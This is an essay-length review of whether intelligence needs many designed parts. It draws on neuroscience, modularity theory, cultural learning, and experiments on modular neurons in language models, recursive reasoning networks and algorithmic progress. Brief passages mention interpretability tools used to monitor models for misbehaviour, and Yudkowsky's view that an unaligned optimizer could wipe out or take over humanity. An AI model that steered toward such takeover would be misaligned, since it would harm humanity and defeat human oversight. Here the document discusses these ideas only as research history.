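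### A uniform cortex with specialised areas

If intelligence comes mostly from one learning procedure, we might expect the brain tissue that carries it out to look much the same everywhere. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex consists of similar columns of cells, which all process their signals in the same way. According to *The life of the cortical column*, he wrote that "there is nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". On this view, the motor cortex controls movement only because of what it is connected to.

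Later work has contradicted part of his evidence, a study that found about 110 neurons in every small sample column, wherever in the cortex it came from. Herculano-Houzel's chapter reports that the number of neurons under a given area of cortical surface differs at least threefold between primate species, and later studies found that it also differs between areas of a single brain.

Other researchers have looked for uniformity in the connections instead, and proposed a "canonical microcircuit" that repeats throughout the cortex. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit*, object that this circuit is based on the primary visual cortex, an extreme case with very dense cells in sharply separate layers. Most other areas have sparser cells and less distinct layers. Researchers have since mapped small pieces of mouse cortex connection by connection, and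 *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* describes the many similarities between areas as enormous support for a common circuit. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* also supports a common circuit, but limits its theory to sensory areas because the frontal cortex seems to perform different computations.

The cortex is probably best described as a common plan with local variations, and specifying those variations doesn't take much information. If the plan had 100 adjustable settings and each of the 52 areas on the anatomists' map had its own values, storing them all at one byte per setting would take 5,200 bytes.

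The ferret experiments that Cannell relies on directly tested whether one brain area can do another's job. Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* reports that the auditory cortex then developed the kind of edge detectors normally found in the visual cortex. The ferrets could also use it to see, though not quite as well as usual. Some blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes process those echoes partly in what would normally be visual cortex.

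This is strong evidence that signals from the senses help determine what a piece of cortex does. It is weaker evidence that one procedure underlies all thought, because seeing and hearing are similar problems that both involve finding patterns in a stream of signals from a sense organ. Nobody has turned auditory cortex into an area for planning. The rewired ferrets' poorer vision could also mean that auditory cortex isn't fully interchangeable with visual cortex, although Cannell suggests that the crude surgery may be the cause.

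Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, note that virtually every healthy human brain has the same broad set of specialised areas, including separate networks for language, understanding other people's minds, reasoning about physical objects, and logic and mathematics. This is weaker evidence that intelligence is intrinsically complex than it first appears, because an area can be in the same place in everyone without having evolved for its task. Literate adults, for example, have a small area that responds to written words, in nearly the same place whatever language they read, yet writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced an area for it. Learning to read repurposes this area, presumably because it was already well connected for the task.

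The brain can also rearrange itself. Language is usually on the left, but some people have it on the right and speak just as well. Han and colleagues add that children who have a whole hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy can grow up with close to normal abilities. This would be hard to explain if each ability depended on one particular piece of tissue. But the remaining hemisphere has its own versions of most areas, so these children don't have to build everything from nothing.

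Specialisation might even be a way to save energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and if each kind of task has its own neurons, most neurons can stay inactive at any moment. In that case, the brain's specialised areas would reflect the need to save energy rather than the number of parts intelligence requires.

Much of the variety in the brain's cell types lies outside the cortex. For the 2023 atlas *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, Siletti and colleagues recorded which genes were active in more than three million cell nuclei from about a hundred places in the brain. They sorted the nuclei into 461 groups and 3,313 subgroups, and found especially great variety among neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, which evolved much earlier than the cortex. We would expect this if Byrnes is right that a fairly uniform part of the brain learns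 while an older part contains many specific rules. But the number of cell types is only a rough guide to the number of mechanisms, because one type may serve several circuits. Much of the hindbrain's variety may also have more to do with breathing or swallowing than with thinking.

### Tooby, Cosmides and Fodor on modules

Tooby and Cosmides based their modular view more on the problems our ancestors had to solve than on anatomy. They argue that a good method for choosing food is useless for choosing a mate, because success means something different in each case. Natural selection should therefore have produced a separate program for each important problem, an idea psychologists call massive modularity.

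Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel must have an even number on its back. To check the rule, you need to turn over A and 7, but most people don't choose 7. By their figures, fewer than a quarter of people solve puzzles of this kind. If the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. When a puzzle is about catching cheaters, 65 to 80 per cent of people get it right.

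Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have an evolved program for detecting cheaters. They got similar results with invented customs, so practice with a particular rule doesn't explain them. But children spend years arguing about who has broken which rule, and a general learning procedure might learn to spot cheaters from this practice and then apply the skill to new customs.

Tooby and Cosmides's argument about food and mates is strongest against a learner with only one measure of success. Byrnes's two-part model of the brain avoids this objection because the older part can reward eating and courtship by different standards, while one procedure learns how to achieve both. The many separate programs would then consist mostly of goals and need much less separate machinery for reaching them.

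Fodor believed in modules but thought massive modularity went much too far. For him, a module is above all a system that can't use everything the person knows. In a familiar illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. The lines still look unequal after the person measures them, so the visual system evidently can't use what the person has just found out. Fodor thought perception and language worked like this but ordinary thinking couldn't, because anything we know may turn out to be relevant to what we believe, as when a detective solves a murder by remembering a train timetable.

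He also argued that modules need something more general. A program for detecting cheaters has to switch on when people are making a deal and stay off when they are playing football. Whatever tells these situations apart must be able to recognise both, so it can't be specialised for either. A defender of modules could reply that several simple cues might be enough to tell them apart, without a single general system. That seems plausible for recognising a snake, but less so for recognising a dispute over a contract.

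Pietraszewski and Wertz argued in 2022 that much of this dispute rests on a confusion. Egeland explains their reasoning in *Making sense of the modularity debate* (2024). They say that critics use Fodor's definition, which only makes sense when we describe a mind as a person with beliefs, some of which a module can't access. Evolutionary psychologists, they say, are describing mechanisms and call any mechanism with a function a "module". Pietraszewski and Wertz consider massive modularity "boringly axiomatic" because natural selection is the only natural process known to produce such mechanisms.

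Egeland thinks their argument has false premises and glosses over real empirical disagreements. For example, he points out that Fodor clearly discusses mechanisms too in his later work. The word "module" is ambiguous, but their solution makes the theory almost empty. If any mechanism with a function is a module, then a brain with one general learning mechanism is also modular, since learning is a function. Cannell could agree that the mind consists entirely of modules and still think that one of them does nearly everything. The useful question is how many mechanisms the genome specifies separately, and we can't settle that by defining "module".

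### What people learn from each other

Another explanation of human ability is that much of its complexity lies outside the brain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people succeed mainly because they learn from each other, so useful knowledge builds up over many generations. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless prepared in a particular way. The explorers copied only part of the method and starved while eating the fern. Their general intelligence didn't help them rediscover in a few weeks what the local people had worked out over a very long time.

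A simple model shows why small differences in learning could have large effects. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction f of its skills and invents one new skill. A generation with K skills is then followed by one with fK + 1, and the number eventually settles at 1/(1 − f). A population that passes on half its skills ends up with 2, one that passes on 90 per cent ends up with 10, and one that passes on 99 per cent ends up with 100. A modest improvement in copying could therefore have greatly increased what people can do, which would explain how a few million years were enough. The model leaves out that skills build on each other and that larger groups invent more.

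In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at learning from others and understanding what others meant. This suggests that humans start with an advantage in social learning in particular. But the children had already spent more than two years among people who talked to them and showed them things, and the experimenters were human too, so some of the difference may come from experience.

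History also fits the cultural account. People have had modern brains for at least a hundred thousand years but have farmed for only about twelve thousand, and nearly all of science is less than five hundred years old. Genes can't have changed much in that last five hundred years. Like Hanson's view of the mind as a stock of tools, this implies that much of an intelligent adult's ability consists of knowledge that other people discovered.

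Culture can't replace the learner's own abilities, though. In the twentieth century, several families and researchers brought up chimpanzees in human homes, with toys, meals at the table and constant attention. The chimpanzees learned to use cups and spoons, and some learned dozens of signs, but none of them learned to hold an ordinary conversation.

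## What trained AI systems show

Researchers can read an artificial network's training code, record each artificial neuron while the network runs, disable any part of it, or train a second copy without that part. They cannot run a similar retraining experiment on a chimpanzee, which would require adding whatever its brain lacks for conversation and raising the animal again.

### Specialised neurons that nobody designed

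Han and colleagues noted that nearly all human brains share specialised areas, and asked whether language models develop a similar division of labour, which their engineers don't build in. They studied six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters each. The models had learned mainly by predicting the next piece of text, with some later training in following instructions.

The models attempted 46 kinds of task: eight about language, 20 about arithmetic, logic and computer code, nine about how objects behave, and nine about people's feelings, beliefs and relationships. Every question came in two versions with slightly different wording and different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A question counted only if the model got both versions right.

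To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used a method called attribution patching. For a question about grammar, the model reads "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". A program records how active each neuron is in both cases. It then calculates how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if the neuron became slightly more active. The neuron's score is

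score = (activity for "keys" − activity for "key") × effect on the preference

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activity adds 0.2 to the preference for "are". Its score is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A neuron whose activity differs even more between the two nouns still scores zero if it has no effect on the verb.

Each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons of the kind studied. Swapping the activity of one neuron at a time would take more than a million runs per question. Calculus can estimate all the effects at once, but this assumes that doubling the change in a neuron doubles its effect, which is only roughly true.

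For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the questions and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. They then compared tasks by dividing the number of neurons that two sets share by the number that appear in either set. This overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each set has 2,000 neurons, two tasks from one domain share about 460, and two from different domains share about 115. Two random sets of that size would share about two. Even unrelated tasks therefore have many important neurons in common, perhaps because every task requires the model to read a question and produce an answer.

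A neuron's high score doesn't prove that the model depends on it, so Han and colleagues also tried disrupting the neurons, an experiment known as ablation. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another task, replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been for the other version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The language neurons were the most selective, since interfering with them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains.

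In a separate demonstration, researchers asked one of the models how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. When they switched off its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Switching off its physical-reasoning neurons instead left its English correct but led it to the wrong conclusions. These groups of neurons are fairly modular by Simon's test of near-decomposability.

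How clear the modules look depends on the method. The main ablation feeds the model misleading information rather than only removing information. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to zero or to their average activity in one of the models, the loss within formal reasoning was 6 to 8 points instead of 33, though still well above the loss in other domains. When they counted the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, tasks in the same domain overlapped 1.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. For social reasoning, the difference in ablation losses was not statistically significant.

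A program also sorted the tasks into groups by how many neurons they shared, and the groups matched the four domains closely, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But the program was set to make four groups, so this can't show that four is the right number. A finer sorting might find ten modules or fifty.

Han and colleagues checked whether the same structure might appear simply because questions about people use different words from questions about arithmetic. They sorted the tasks by the meaning of their sentences instead, and this matched the domains only about half as well (0.39). They also ran the experiment on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions right for 77 per cent of the language questions but for only 3 to 9 per cent of the questions in the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Its neurons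 separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The researchers take this as a sign that the modules come from solving the problems and not from the vocabulary.

The GPT-2 result is less decisive than the check on sentence meaning. GPT-2 did worse than guessing because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a question. Attribution patching is used to find neurons that make the answer change, so it can reveal little about a model whose answer hardly ever changes.

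Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In 2025 AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain scanning to find neurons that language tasks depend on, but the method worked less consistently for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues found only some separation between grammar and word meaning on one side and reasoning and factual knowledge on the other. The evidence from smaller networks is clearer. Dobs and colleagues trained one network to recognise both faces and objects, and it split into two parts, one for each. A single training procedure can evidently produce the same split that brain damage reveals in some people.

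These experiments also bear on why brains specialise. Han and colleagues suggest that the reason is interference. Someone who reads a detective novel may have to follow the logic of an alibi, guess at motives and picture the path of a bullet in the same paragraph. If the same neurons did all of this, the signals could get mixed up, and learning more about bullets could make the network worse at guessing motives. Saving energy can't be the whole reason for specialisation, because nothing in a language model's training penalises it for using more neurons.

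The neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers, so the modules don't form successive levels like Yudkowsky's. Only language neurons appear in the early layers, which fits the idea that the model first works out what a sentence means.

An objective as short as predicting text can produce a system with specialised parts that nobody planned. This weakens the argument that a mind with many parts must have had many separate designs, but it doesn't show that intelligence is simple, because the models have billions of parameters and learned from an enormous amount of text. People with modular brains wrote that text, so models and brains did not develop their similarities as independently as bats and birds developed wings. Showing that a capable system needs modules would also require trying and failing to train an equally capable one without them.

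### A hierarchy that made little difference

Designers can also build the divisions in by hand. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, describes HRM, a network with only 27 million parameters, inspired by the different speeds at which parts of the brain work. A slow module plans while a fast one handles details. The two take turns updating a shared internal state until they produce an answer. An outer loop then feeds the answer back into the network for another attempt, up to 16 times.

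Sapient, a company in Singapore, reported that HRM scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM, it scored 32 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes what happened when its researchers changed one part at a time.

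They first replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it. With a single pass through the outer loop, the two designs did equally well. HRM also uses more computation than a transformer of the same size, which may explain part of the gap.

The outer loop mattered much more. One round of refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from training with the loop, not from using it afterwards. When limited to a single pass after training, a network trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

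HRM was also less general than its score suggested. When it answers a puzzle, it gets only the new grid and an identification number, not the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. When ARC Prize's researchers trained it only on examples from the test puzzles, leaving out the 560 other training puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent. It was mostly learning a separate small program for each puzzle, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data.

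Later in 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* replaced the hierarchy with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million parameters that repeatedly improves its own answer. According to ARC Prize, it scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, slightly better than HRM, with about a quarter of the parameters and one level instead of two. Like HRM, it relies on the number assigned to each puzzle, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy fell to zero when that number was missing or wrong. Nearly 11 percentage points of its score came from answering 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote.

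*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also suggests that the loop matters. It compares five designs on grid puzzles. HRM and the other networks that reuse their own output made steadily fewer mistakes over 16 steps, whereas an ordinary transformer still had more than 30 cells wrong at the end. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how narrow the learned skill can be. After training on 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles, HRM solved about 64 per cent of new ones but none of the much easier 4 × 4 puzzles. The paper's own design, which has only 2 million parameters, builds in the rule that the symbols in a puzzle are interchangeable. As in the convolutional networks Brooks discussed, the designer supplies a simple rule so that the network does not have to learn it.

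In these experiments, repeating one procedure many times helped a great deal, while arranging it in two levels helped little. Soar similarly runs the same cycle at every level. But a Sudoku puzzle requires one kind of reasoning and no long-term planning. LeCun wants levels so that a machine can plan a journey without thinking about every footstep, and grid puzzles don't test that ability.

### Designed structure around a trained model

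Engineers also add structure after training. A scaffold is ordinary code that gives a model tools, memory or a control loop. It may be a few dozen lines or a large system of planners and reviewers. In 2024 researchers at Princeton University built SWE-agent, a scaffold with special commands for searching and editing programs. The language model GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18 per cent of 300 real reported bugs with these commands and 11 per cent with an ordinary command line.

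Members of the same project later released mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines long and goes back to the ordinary command line. With newer models, it has fixed more than 60 per cent of the bugs in a similar collection. The comparison isn't controlled, because both the models and the scaffold changed, but it suggests that the newer models had learned in training much of what the special commands had helped earlier models do, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

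These scores count a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. METR's *Notes*, a series from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes written by recent agents. A more elaborate scaffold might therefore be worth having for work the tests don't measure, such as making a fix easy for other programmers to read.

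### Few ideas or many

Hanson expects progress to come from many small gains and asked for data showing that AI innovations are unusually large. The best attempt so far to measure their size is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and they wanted to know which ideas produced that gain.

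Researchers took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, such as newer ways to represent the position of a word or to adjust the parameters. Most of these improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains had simply multiplied, the modern transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the design it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the researchers couldn't test, the total gain was about 76-fold, far below the estimated 22,000-fold.

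Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by looking at larger amounts of computation. They trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and were common in language models before the transformer, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. If an advantage of 8 times doubled with every tenfold increase in computation, it would reach 8 × 2^6 = 512 times after six such increases. Someone who tested the design only on a small computer would see a useful improvement but miss most of its value.

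The other gain that depends on scale comes from choosing how to divide computation between the size of the network and the amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed a rule that most extra computation should go into larger networks. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and the amount of text should grow equally, so a hundredfold increase in computation calls for a network ten times as large and ten times as much text. The earlier rule was wrong partly because it was based on small experiments.

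Projecting these results to the computing budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown. Because gains multiply, it is easiest to compare them in doublings.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Balancing network size and text | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| All the other changes | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 |

Two changes, the transformer and the rule that model size and training text should grow equally, account for 88 per cent of the doublings, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent. This looks more like Hanson's product with four large design choices than the one with a hundred small ones. In Kolmogorov's terms, both changes added almost nothing to the length of the learning procedure. Karpathy's 200-line program already contains a small transformer, and the rule about size and text fits on one line.

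This is the strongest measurement in favour of a few simple ideas, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest network that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, far fewer than the models of 2023. When they made the difference in growth rates 25 per cent larger or smaller, the two big changes still accounted for most of the progress, but the exact factors changed. Engineers have also spent much more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total of 3,360 still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from many small improvements.

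Counting ideas is difficult too. The transformer appeared in one paper in 2017 but combined several earlier inventions, including attention, which lets a network pick out the relevant words in a text. A historian could count it as one idea or half a dozen. Gundlach and colleagues also did not run experiments on the choice of training text and left out reinforcement learning, which became much more important after 2023.

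The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Some recent transformers contain many expert subnetworks and use only a few of them for each word, which makes them about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The measured efficiency of a series of such models with growing budgets rises by about 63 per cent a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but stays constant if it is an ordinary transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until someone has enough computing power to use it. Any count of good ideas would then partly measure how much computing power people had.

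The results of one public contest are much closer to Hanson's view. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. According to the website 4o4-ai's summary of an analysis by METR, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and made training about 31 times as fast. That is an average gain of about 4.6 per cent per record, since 1.046^77 ≈ 32. But every entry trains the same small model, so an idea that helps only at a larger scale can't set a record.

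### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, all much larger, after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The test used a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't seen. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

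The numbers look small because they are logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, a fall of 0.022 means that the model gives the correct next token about 1.02 times its previous probability, and a fall of 0.156 means about 1.17 times. Over 100 tokens, the correct text becomes about 9 times as probable in the slower case and about 6 million times as probable in the faster one.

A jump like this could come from one brilliant idea or from many ordinary improvements applied at once. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes the second explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company accumulated improvements and then applied them all in a few larger training runs. If researchers find one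 improvement of 5 per cent every month for two years and use none until the end, efficiency jumps by a factor of 1.05^24 ≈ 3.2 in a single step. A sudden fall in the curve is therefore compatible with both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's.

Part of the jump could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the data may not correct for this (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. But the sevenfold estimate depends on how one draws the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times. It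 adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

A bigger difficulty is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a general measure of capability as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage at all. (He is the same Jared Kaplan who published the rule for computing budgets in 2020, and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

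The timing doesn't match either. Techkoll reports that two general measures of capability show no break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) earlier found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

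Reasoning models are probably the best recent candidate for a single idea with large effects. But the loss curve and the study by Gundlach and colleagues both measure how much compute a system needs to learn to predict text, which may or may not be the hard part of building a machine that matches people at everything. Neither shows how many ideas it took to make reasoning models work, or how many more such a machine would need.

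### How hard it is to explain a finished network

For several years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break trained networks down fully into understandable components and describe how those components work together to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team had moved much of its effort to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating parts of a model's internal activity into ordinary language is going better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models.

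Difficulty was only one reason for the change. Lindsey also mentions that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and that Anthropic needs to investigate cases of misbehaviour now. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had made a similar move a year earlier, which they describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress.

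Neuroscientists can't record every neuron in a living human brain, which explains some of their difficulties. Anthropic's researchers can read every number in their own models and know exactly how each layer calculates its output, yet the models' overall behaviour is still hard to work out. This makes the models complex in Simon's sense. It is good evidence that the finished system is complex, even when the program that trained it is short, but weaker evidence that no simple account exists, since the researchers may just lack the right concepts.

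## What authors have revised or withdrawn

Most of the theories in this debate predate the trained networks that researchers now use to test them. Several authors have since changed their minds, though often not about the claims they are best known for.

### Yudkowsky and the alien mind

Soon after Yudkowsky put his draft online in 2002, a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that Yudkowsky's design for an AI looked much like his account of human intelligence. Yudkowsky didn't want to copy the human mind, which he considered a hack produced by natural selection. But he had described human thinking in levels and hadn't proposed any other levels for the AI.

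Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and said it might be possible in theory but was probably too difficult for human engineers, who wouldn't understand something so alien as they built it. By 2008 he regarded this argument as an excuse. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he argues that people who really understand a thing can usually rebuild it in almost any shape, while people who don't understand flight, for example, suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

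He changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. Until then he had compared natural selection, which tries everything out in reality, with human intelligence, which can look ahead. With only two examples, he treated them as opposites. His story added a physical effect that worked backwards in time. If the effect required event C, B had to happen first to cause C, and A had to happen before that to cause B. Nothing in this chain thinks or evolves, but it still brings about a particular outcome. He looked for what all three had in common and arrived at the idea of an optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

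Ten coins can lie in 1,024 arrangements of heads and tails. Anything that reliably leaves all ten showing heads is an optimization process in Yudkowsky's sense, because it narrows those possibilities to one. It could be a person turning the coins over or a machine that tosses each coin until it lands heads. The human mind was now just one example of such a process, so Yudkowsky no longer had a reason to start from it.

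In his new picture, a mind has a model that connects actions to outcomes and a utility function that scores the outcomes. This is close to AIXI, and both describe what a mind does but not how many parts it needs.

A reader, Roko, objected that not every mind is an optimization process of this kind. His counterexample was a three-line program that outputs A, then B, then starts again. Another reader answered that this program perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to an alternating history and 0 to any other. Roko replied that he had meant functions that score single states of the world, because every possible agent trivially maximises some function of whole histories. Yudkowsky agreed that humans aren't really utility maximisers but stood by his insight. But if a three-line program can qualify, we can learn very little from the definition about how complicated a mind has to be.

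The idea changed his views about goals the most. He had once expected a superintelligence to discover the right values for itself, if there were any. Now he saw that an optimizer would steer the future toward whatever its utility function ranked highest, and that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already told him on a mailing list in December 1998 that a highly intelligent AI needn't be moral.

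### What he did and didn't withdraw

Yudkowsky also posted a general warning on his homepage about his early work. He called most of it "horrifically obsolete" and told readers to assume that a different person with the same name had written anything from 2001 or earlier. He described 2002 and 2003, the period that includes the chapter on levels, as "an iffy call". When one reader asked which ideas he had given up, another mentioned his old views on morality but not the levels.

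Yudkowsky stopped using the human mind as the starting point for designing an AI not long after the 2002 draft, some years before he wrote his 2008 account. His claim that no simple principle lies behind intelligence doesn't depend on that choice. Someone could copy the brain because they think it runs on one simple procedure, or design something quite unlike a brain that still has hundreds of parts. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have said explicitly since then whether he still holds the claim about simple principles, so we have to infer his view from what he has said about particular methods.

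In 2008 he thought little of either main tradition in AI. He wrote that the old symbolic systems, which reason with hand-written rules, would never become generally intelligent, even on a computer as big as the moon. He complained that people had been marketing neural networks as a revolutionary new idea for thirty years, but added that their lack of success so far didn't prove anything in particular. His more lasting objection was that nobody could see how a neural network made its decisions, which would make a powerful one very hard to trust.

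In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo published in late 2021, Yudkowsky said he still wasn't convinced that one could simply extend the GPT design to 300 trillion parameters, train it on ten trillion samples and get human-level performance. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected stacked transformer layers to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. In a TED talk the same year, he guessed that AI would overtake humanity after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer.

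This guess is hard to reconcile with the 2002 research plan. The transformer was a large advance, but a small transformer fits into Karpathy's 200-line program. If he expects two more such ideas to be enough, he presumably no longer thinks that programmers have to design crude versions of a great many subsystems. But he also described current models in that talk as giant, inscrutable matrices of numbers, so he evidently hasn't come to think that the finished system is simple. I think the most natural reading is that he still expects the finished system to be complex but no longer thinks people have to design that complexity, though he called his guess a wild one and wasn't discussing the 2002 chapter.

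### The dispute over his record

In June 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's opinions on AI risk much more weight than those of other experts. As part of his case, he cited the 2002 chapter and related articles. He thought they were probably wrong because nobody had since built anything significant on them, even though Yudkowsky had apparently expected a successor to the design to let a small group build AGI.

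The writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, disagreed. He said Yudkowsky had claimed that deep learning (training networks with many layers) and evolutionary methods would be extremely dangerous when they worked, not that they couldn't work. Branwen also thought that recent progress looked much more like what Yudkowsky had expected than what Hanson had. A few dozen lines of code can now describe a general design that, given enough computing power, solves problems in many fields, and small changes to those lines can greatly change what it can do.

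Branwen's first point only just fits the chapter, where Yudkowsky allowed that general-purpose networks might conceivably learn concepts but strongly doubted that people's minds work that way. Branwen's second point fits Yudkowsky's position in the 2008 debate much better than his position in 2002, when he told researchers to stop hoping for roughly that kind of thing, a general design in a few dozen lines.

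Garfinkel mostly used the chapter's lack of successors as evidence that it wasn't a promising path to AGI, and it is good evidence of that. It is weaker evidence about whether human thought has five levels, because a theory can describe the brain correctly and still be of no use to an engineer. Yudkowsky had called his account descriptive.

Garfinkel didn't think Hanson did very well in the comparison either. He called Cyc a clear dead end and thought Hanson had overestimated the importance of having many modules. But he considered Hanson's emphasis on computing power and content closer to the truth than Yudkowsky's idea that a small team in a basement could have a few deep insights and build an AI that takes over the world.

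Branwen admitted that he and Yudkowsky had been wrong about when neural networks would succeed. In 2008 even an enthusiast could point to little more than winning contests in recognising simple handwritten digits. Branwen thought Shane Legg had come closest, by predicting human-level AI for the mid-2020s, but partly for the wrong reason. Legg was excited about new discoveries in neuroscience and, by Branwen's account, expected DeepMind to combine brain-inspired modules into a general intelligence. The leading designs ended up looking very little like a brain. If Branwen is right, Legg's date held up better than his expectation that general intelligence would be built from many parts.

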